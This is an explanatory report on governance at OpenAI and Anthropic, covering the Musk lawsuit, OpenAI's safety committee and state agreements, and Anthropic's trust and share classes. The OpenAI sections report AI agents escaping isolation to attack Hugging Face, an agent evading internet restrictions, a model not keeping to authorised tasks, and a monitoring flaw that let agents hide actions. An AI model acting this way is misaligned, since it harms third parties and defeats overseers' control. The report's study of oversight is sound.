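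Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, was asked to assume this was true. He said a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also thought the nonprofit had given up too much in its deals with Microsoft. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more, according to Piedmont Exedra.

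The court never decided who was right. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk said he would appeal. The testimony about Altman therefore remains evidence from one side's witnesses, some of whom had lost a fight with him. However, they testified under oath, and their accounts broadly agree with what Toner had said two years earlier.

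### Why the dismissal did not hold

Nobody overruled the board in law. The directors gave way because OpenAI was about to lose most of what made it worth controlling.

OpenAI's employees could all leave, because California does not enforce agreements that bar workers from joining a competitor and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many had a lot of money at stake in the share sale, which was unlikely to go ahead at a valuation of $86 billion if the company collapsed. Once most employees expected their colleagues to leave, staying became unattractive even to someone who distrusted Altman. The number of signatures on the letter therefore overstates employees' confidence in him. Campbell told the jury that she signed it because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety.

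Microsoft supplied the computing power on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. According to press reports at the time, it had paid only part of a $10 billion investment agreed that year, much of which was credit for its cloud services. Its licence let it use OpenAI's existing technology, and Nadella said publicly that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared. The directors could cut Microsoft off from later systems by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI, but this power did not help them because nobody seriously claimed that GPT-4 was AGI.

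The directors could remove Altman from OpenAI but could not stop him from doing the same work elsewhere with the same people. By Monday the likely alternative to reinstating him was an Altman laboratory inside Microsoft, a company with no duty to put humanity before its shareholders. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred to take him back. Toner had taken the opposite view during the crisis, reportedly telling executives that the destruction of the company could be consistent with the mission. Which view was right depends on whether breaking up OpenAI would have slowed the development of dangerous AI or merely moved it, and Nadella's offer made the second outcome much more likely.

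The directors might still have won over some of the staff if they had explained their decision. They gave almost no specifics, partly to protect Murati, who had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. They had counted on her to calm the employees, but within days she was helping to lead the revolt. Shear, whom they had chosen as chief executive, reportedly threatened to leave unless they could document their reasons.

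### Amoral drift or bad process

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate-law scholar, sees the episode as an example of "amoral drift", a term that Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) credits to the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Their original case is a takeover. Suppose a share is worth $100 while the company avoids a harmful but profitable activity, and would be worth $120 if the company took it up. A bidder who plans to do so offers $110. A small shareholder may dislike the harm, but her few shares will not decide the result, so she may as well take the extra $10. If the others reason the same way, the bidder wins, even if the shareholders as a group would have given up the money to prevent the harm.

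OpenAI's employees were in much the same position as the small shareholders in a takeover, although no bidder could buy control of OpenAI because the nonprofit was not for sale. Each employee could protect a large financial stake by signing the letter, and no single signature decided the outcome. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, likewise traces Altman's reinstatement to an investor that was also a supplier and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace.

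Tallarita concludes that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both its investors and its executives, and that the profit motive will be hard to contain even with an inventive corporate structure. In *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, Tallarita (2024) also warns that policymakers could make a fatal mistake by relying on AI companies to regulate themselves.

The opposing view is that the structure worked and the directors used it badly. They dismissed a popular chief executive without a full inquiry, a prepared successor or a warning to their main partner, and then would not say why. Any board that did this might have lost, whatever its legal form. If WilmerHale's findings are right, the dispute also had little to do with profit or safety, and amoral drift would then explain Altman's return much better than his dismissal. McCauley's testimony makes it harder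 to set safety aside, because a board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot oversee safety.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both of Harvard Law School, worry about the opposite failure, that directors whom investors cannot remove may sacrifice a great deal of other people's money to their own idea of the mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines OpenAI and Anthropic, which has an independent trust choose some of its directors. According to Governance Intelligence, the paper describes a "deep and potentially unmanageable tension" between investors and directors charged with protecting humanity. The title refers to the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought its owner, Unilever, over sales in Israeli-occupied territory. On their view, it was useful that OpenAI's employees and investors could resist the four directors who dismissed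 Altman without giving reasons.

The dismissal might well have held if the directors had prepared better. The staff letter was partly a response to their silence, and a detailed public case that Murati and Sutskever continued to support could have divided the employees. But the directors had to get the process almost exactly right, because they had no authority outside OpenAI and Microsoft was able to hire the entire company within a weekend. Most boards that mishandle a dismissal do not face such a partner. A regulator with statutory power over frontier models could have applied the same rules to Microsoft. McCauley told the court that OpenAI's failures were a reason for stronger government regulation, since it was "very suboptimal" to leave such decisions to one chief executive.

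## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the state attorneys general

OpenAI lost its best-known safety team soon after its new directors joined. In July 2023 the company had formed a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers into other groups.

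Leike said that OpenAI had not kept its promise of a fixed amount of computing power for one team working on one problem. Altman reaffirmed the promise that summer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, but he now spoke of at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety in general, which could include teaching ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests. No published figures show whether OpenAI met either version.

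OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. However, researchers can spend more time on safety without getting a larger share of the company's computing power.

### A committee of directors

Later in May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee made up of Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Altman. It had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices and recommend changes. Altman, as chief executive, was therefore helping to review his own management.

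The board changed the committee's membership in September 2024. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, also served. OpenAI called the new committee independent and said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee was independent of management, but its members were OpenAI directors, and Altman still sat on the full board.

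### What the two states secured in 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that could easily have left the committee with nothing to control, because the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and of California, where it operates, supervise charities and could object. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

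Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024, hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances, and worked with California's Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI changed the plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. In late October 2025, the two states agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

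The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares let the Foundation alone appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or issue other shares that vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

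On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests, unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes this rule as the most important concession. OpenAI has not published how it separates safety decisions from business decisions, and many decisions are both. For example, another month of testing reduces risk but also costs revenue.

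The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the Foundation. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's risk thresholds would allow a model's release. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

California also obtained some rights for itself:

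- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations before those meetings.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a reduction of its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the matter at the Foundation's expense.
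- The Foundation must give notice before any material change to the committee's authority.
- Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing.

Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. Neither state can halt a model under these agreements, and neither has an explicit right to see safety test results, but the 21-day notice period is long enough to ask a judge to step in. OpenAI cannot simply withdraw from the California agreement as it could from a voluntary commitment, and Bonta obtained these terms when no statute offered anything comparable.

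Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to the charity's mission, but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. The company also has to publish OpenAI's 2018 charter, a smaller commitment that has proved unexpectedly useful. Because of it, the charter's promise to assist a careful rival was still on the company's website in September 2026, although OpenAI had left that promise out of its new principles.

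### How an order to stop a release would travel

OpenAI has never described a halt from start to finish, but the agreements and its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, give the likely route.

1. Staff test the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether it has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and executives then decide whether to release it.
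2. The committee reviews the case. It can ask for more data, require further safeguards or forbid the release.
3. The order passes from the Foundation to the company, which is a separate legal entity. California's agreement therefore requires a contract between them that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.
4. If the company refused, the Foundation could presumably sue under the contract, or remove the company's directors and appoint others. California could also go to court to enforce its own agreement.

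On paper, Altman and the company's board cannot reverse the committee's decisions, but the Foundation's board probably can. It gave the committee its powers by written consent in September 2024, and a board can normally narrow the powers it grants a committee or replace the committee's members. The Foundation's board would have to notify California first but would not need the state's permission.

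The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company have nearly the same members. Until September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the committee stopped an important model, most of the directors deciding whether to support the committee would also be responsible for the company's business, Altman among them. They would have a legal duty to consider only the mission, but a director who wants to release a model can usually find a reason why releasing it serves the mission. For example, OpenAI itself says that fast release helps society adapt.

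It is also unclear how early in a model's development the committee can act, because OpenAI has published neither the written consent nor the contract. The agreement expressly mentions halting a release. But the committee's general task covers "model development and deployment", and its approval right over safety actions might well extend to a training run or to testing inside the company.

### Two delays

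The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed releases on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

This is a better record than any published for Google's internal reviewers, and Kolter gave it under oath. But he did not say in that testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. He also described requests rather than orders. OpenAI's agreement to a request does not show how it would respond to an order it disliked, and nobody has yet had to test whether the contract works.

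### The breach, the pauses and Astra

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, got around barriers meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 700 of them took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stealing internal credentials and copying several private code repositories. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

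As far as outsiders can tell, staff made the decisions that preceded the attack. Not For Private Gain takes the sequence of events from OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July, after a patch, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

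The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a power to stop their release would have come too late.

In August OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work after concluding that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. It said on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. Public accounts attribute these steps to the company and don't establish whether the committee ordered the pause, approved the restart or was only kept informed. Management did not need an order to stop, because the framework calls for the company to halt further development when a model reaches a critical level.

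OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, having designated it as critical for cyber. The committee existed for decisions like this. The framework contained no safeguards for a critical model. OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level, but it had not revised the document since April 2025. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its precautions. These included isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights, and they may have been good, but the committee had no agreed standard for judging them. The public record does not show whether the committee voted on Astra, attached conditions or asked for a delay.

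The committee's role in two later decisions is also unclear. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause in training its most capable models, after an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably keep to the tasks it was authorised to do. That is the clearest known case of OpenAI giving up a release it had wanted, and the available reports attribute the decision to the company. Executives may have decided on the merits, or they may have expected the committee to refuse. Outsiders could not tell which, and only the second would be evidence that the committee is strong.

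In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with California's SB 53, which makes it enforceable. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework because it mostly covers models released outside the company, and because OpenAI "may" seek outside input under it, whereas the older framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on testing. OpenAI can therefore keep every legally enforceable promise and still fall short of what it told the public it would do. The committee could hold OpenAI to the older framework.

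### Who informs the committee

The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on others to tell them what is happening in a company that trains and tests models continuously. In September 2026 there was no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation was never meant to do. But the agreements entitle the Foundation to staff and resources from the company without charge, and its board decides if the two disagree about how much is reasonable.

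The committee therefore relies mainly on the company's own safety staff for information. Kolter told the court about several groups, including a preparedness team that dealt with the Preparedness Framework (Lopatto and Field, 2026). About 200 people worked on safety in all. Kolter said that other teams were continuing some of the research of the Superalignment and AGI readiness teams, both of which OpenAI had closed.

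The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of the breach, and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two sides largely agree about who now does what, but disagree about whether that arrangement is still a team.

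The new arrangement may be sensible, since a specialist in biological weapons has little reason to work alongside a specialist in hacking. But someone has to combine their separate findings before the committee can judge a model as a whole. That person is presumably Jain, who is part of the management that the committee supervises.

The committee gained an expert of its own in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it and the Foundation's board. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has advised the US government on technology, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment also seems to meet a requirement in the agreements that OpenAI have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. That seat was unfilled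 at the start of September.

Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these numbers were his own beliefs, not the output of a model. He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, which could produce superintelligent systems within months. He also argued that developers train their agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to escape human control and hide that they have done so.

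He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices, and asked people to judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify. The committee is hard to judge by that standard. Someone with his views would presumably vote to stop a model he thought dangerous, but he has one vote, and the public would probably not learn how he used it.

### Three dismissed researchers

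In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

The ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during outside work on safety, according to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI does not appear to have published its evidence. The researchers gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), a letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. They write that Korbak followed the company's existing policies while OpenAI was still drafting rules for an unprecedented investigation. By their account, board members and executives knew that Balesni was working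 with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They say Wang had authorised access to an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to The Information about a new model design that would be harder to monitor.

If OpenAI has evidence that the dismissed employees passed on confidential material, it may have had good grounds to dismiss them. Any company would object to that, even when the work concerns safety. Even so, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders, a danger the letter discusses at length. The dismissed employees asked OpenAI in the letter to write clear rules for working with outside organisations, to stop making models whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and to keep its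 promise to let independent evaluators into the company. They were worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to give those evaluators less access. It is not publicly known whether the committee took up any of this.

### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI had already let outside researchers study how it monitors its agents. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors, The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received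 a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

In three weeks, two visitors found a serious weakness that a company with about 200 safety staff had missed or not yet fixed, which is a strong argument for letting in more visitors.

On 12 September, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

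| Assessor | What it examines | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff; six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of its training, tests and monitoring; a second, broader study still under discussion |
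| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents and researchers; six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own tools; findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

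Apollo has published the most about its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. This improves on the summer trial, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

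Apollo can publish information it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and describe how it limits the findings. OpenAI can also withhold data if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The reported terms do not include an outside arbitrator, so Apollo's remedy in a dispute is to tell readers that information is missing.

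This employee-like access is narrower than what most employees have. The assessors cannot read Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work, and Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that talking to employees matters because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

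OpenAI has reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who works in several laboratories could carry valuable secrets from one to another. No law obliged it to admit anyone. Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to study internal incidents such as the breach, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal. Transluce may come closer to checking compliance in early 2027, when it expects to see how test results affect release decisions.

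None of these assessors can delay a model, but the committee can. It would therefore benefit most from their work, if it received their full findings before making a decision. The terms that OpenAI and the assessors have discussed publicly mainly concern what outsiders may read.

### California goes to court

Bonta sued OpenAI on the day it announced its assessors, making California the first to sue over the cyberattacks. He had opened an investigation by early September and served a subpoena in October. Fifteen other states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

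The suit does not depend on the 2025 agreement. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims under general state law. The first is that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading the public about its safety practices and letting its agents enter other people's systems. The second is that its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance. Bonta wants court orders changing the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The fines would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted very many violations, but an order about how it may train and test models could matter a great deal.

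California is suing both the company and the Foundation, which the state had arranged a year earlier to keep in charge of safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". If he is right, the mission-only rule and the committee did not achieve what he had negotiated them for.

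According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Its complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's and Meta's models have also entered outside systems without permission. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports to his office, and not all of them are confirmed cyberattacks. If states use such reports mainly as evidence against the company that made them, developers may look less hard for incidents. But goodwill alone has not produced prompt reporting either. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* notes that AI companies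 have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

No court has yet ruled on the claims. If the case goes ahead, California can ask for the committee's minutes, its 2024 mandate and its contract with the company. Those documents might settle who decided to resume the tests in July and who approved Astra.

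## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In the days after OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's charter. They gave Anthropic a fairly ordinary board and created a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose a growing share of its directors.

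### One share and the right to choose directors

The trust is meant to have five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's executives picked the first five. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust owns one share of a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but allows its holder to elect and remove certain directors.

The directors the trustees choose have the same legal duties as the rest of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trustees can choose a director who cares about that purpose, but they cannot tell the director how to vote.

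Israel's confidence rested partly on this division. In December 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, still thought that something like Altman's dismissal could happen at Anthropic. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and the trustees would eventually choose most of the board.

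### The timetable

Anthropic created Class T stock in May 2023, when it closed a funding round, and promised the trust a board majority within four years. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with Delaware, the last stage would take effect on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly. By May 2024 the trust could elect one of five directors, and it was due to gain the right to elect a second in July and a third in November.

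The trustees took much longer to fill the seats. They elected Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in May 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement did not specify who had elected him, but the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out by elimination in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust must have. In April the trustees added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the board had seven seats, four of them the trust's.

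| After this event | Directors elected by the trust | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps joins, May 2024 | 1 | 3 |
| Hastings joins, May 2025 | 2 | 3 |
| Liddell joins, February 2026 | 3 | 3 |
| Narasimhan joins, April 2026 | 4 | 3 |
| Kreps resigns, May 2026 | 3 | 3 |

The trust therefore got its majority about 17 months after the date in the 2024 schedule and kept it for little more than a month. It lost the majority when Kreps left, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him.

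Only one of the first five trustees remains, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. Paul Christiano, another of the five, left in 2024 and joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, became a trustee in 2025. The former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar followed in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in July. In October the trustees added the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, which left one seat open (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

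That last seat was open because Cuéllar had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper as a trustee. But a trustee who may later want a job at the company has something to gain from its management, even without owning shares. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce the problem.

Unlike Christiano, none of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may well be good at judging executives and institutions, but they have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to tell them whether a particular model is dangerous.

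### Three against three

In early October 2026 the holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors holding preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had four seats but only three directors, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. A board split along those lines would tie three to three, and loops found that the certificate, as amended in September, lets the chief executive break a tie.

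On most boards a tied motion fails, so either half can block the other. On Anthropic's board, Amodei could use his casting vote to pass a motion that all three of the trust's directors opposed, while they could pass nothing without a vote from the other side. A fourth trust director would have given them a four-to-three majority, and the casting vote would not have mattered. Amodei cannot use it when he has a conflict of interest, which would presumably include a vote on his own dismissal.

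Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. The term includes empty seats, so the description is consistent with the count of three against three.

The count also assumes that directors vote according to who elected them. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all been senior executives and may often agree with management. Razavi might sometimes side with them. No split vote by Anthropic's board is publicly known.

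### The share classes after the flotation

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft filing on 1 June and planned to list on Nasdaq in November 2026. Press estimates of its expected valuation ranged from $1.5 trillion to more than $2 trillion. *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), published in the Irish Times on 19 November, still treated the company as not yet listed. The registration statement divides the common stock into five classes.

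| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One vote per share; 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders, Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes Class T directors | No |
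| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, the founders wanted extra votes because they had split their stake roughly equally among seven people, which would have left them with modest voting power after the IPO. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can direct all of its 50.1% of the vote. The seven also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, including some stock options, so their total share of the vote is higher.

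The Class F vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of ordinary directors, but not the election of Class T directors. At first, this seems to leave the trust with four of the seven board seats. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* described the board that way in September.

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a later Associated Press story from November carried by Boston 25 News, describes a less powerful trust. The trust elects three directors alone, and the founders and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

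Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group controls the election of directors. KSL reported that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee, which can refuse the trust's seventh director.

If the two groups of three disagree, the seventh director decides. Since the trust and the committee both have to accept that person, the seat should go to someone moderate, which may be what Anthropic intended. But if the chief executive keeps his casting vote after the flotation, the trustees would have more reason to compromise on a candidate, because an empty seat would leave a three-to-three tie that the founders' side would win. The trustees also could not remove the seventh director later if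 he or she disappointed them.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the board would have to go to the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority". Under the certificate in force in early October, four board seats belonged to the trustees alone.

The founders could eventually lose their extra votes. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, and Class F begins to lapse when two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once.

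### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic has called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out three ways to amend it:

1. The trustees and the company's board agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the other stockholders agree on a change.
3. A large enough supermajority of the stockholders makes the change without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power over the board.

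The third route matters most but is the hardest to assess, because its terms are in a trust agreement that Anthropic kept private. Loops found nothing in the September certificate that would let stockholders override the trust. One clause allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only if the trust consents. The override and whatever percentage it requires must therefore be in the trust agreement.

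An earlier version of the certificate also protected the trust through the board. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 reading of the document on the website AI Lab Watch, changing the Class T provisions required a special shareholder majority and the votes of at least 75% of directors. On a board of seven, that would mean six votes, so two directors loyal to the trust could block a change if the certificate for the flotation keeps the rule.

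Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That would explain the purpose of the Class E shares, which carry a vote on little else. It would also mean that the trustees need to worry about the founders and employees more than about outside investors. In 2024, Anthropic's critics feared that large investors such as Amazon and Google would combine to remove a trust that got in their way. But strategic partners will mostly hold Class N shares, which have no general vote, and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

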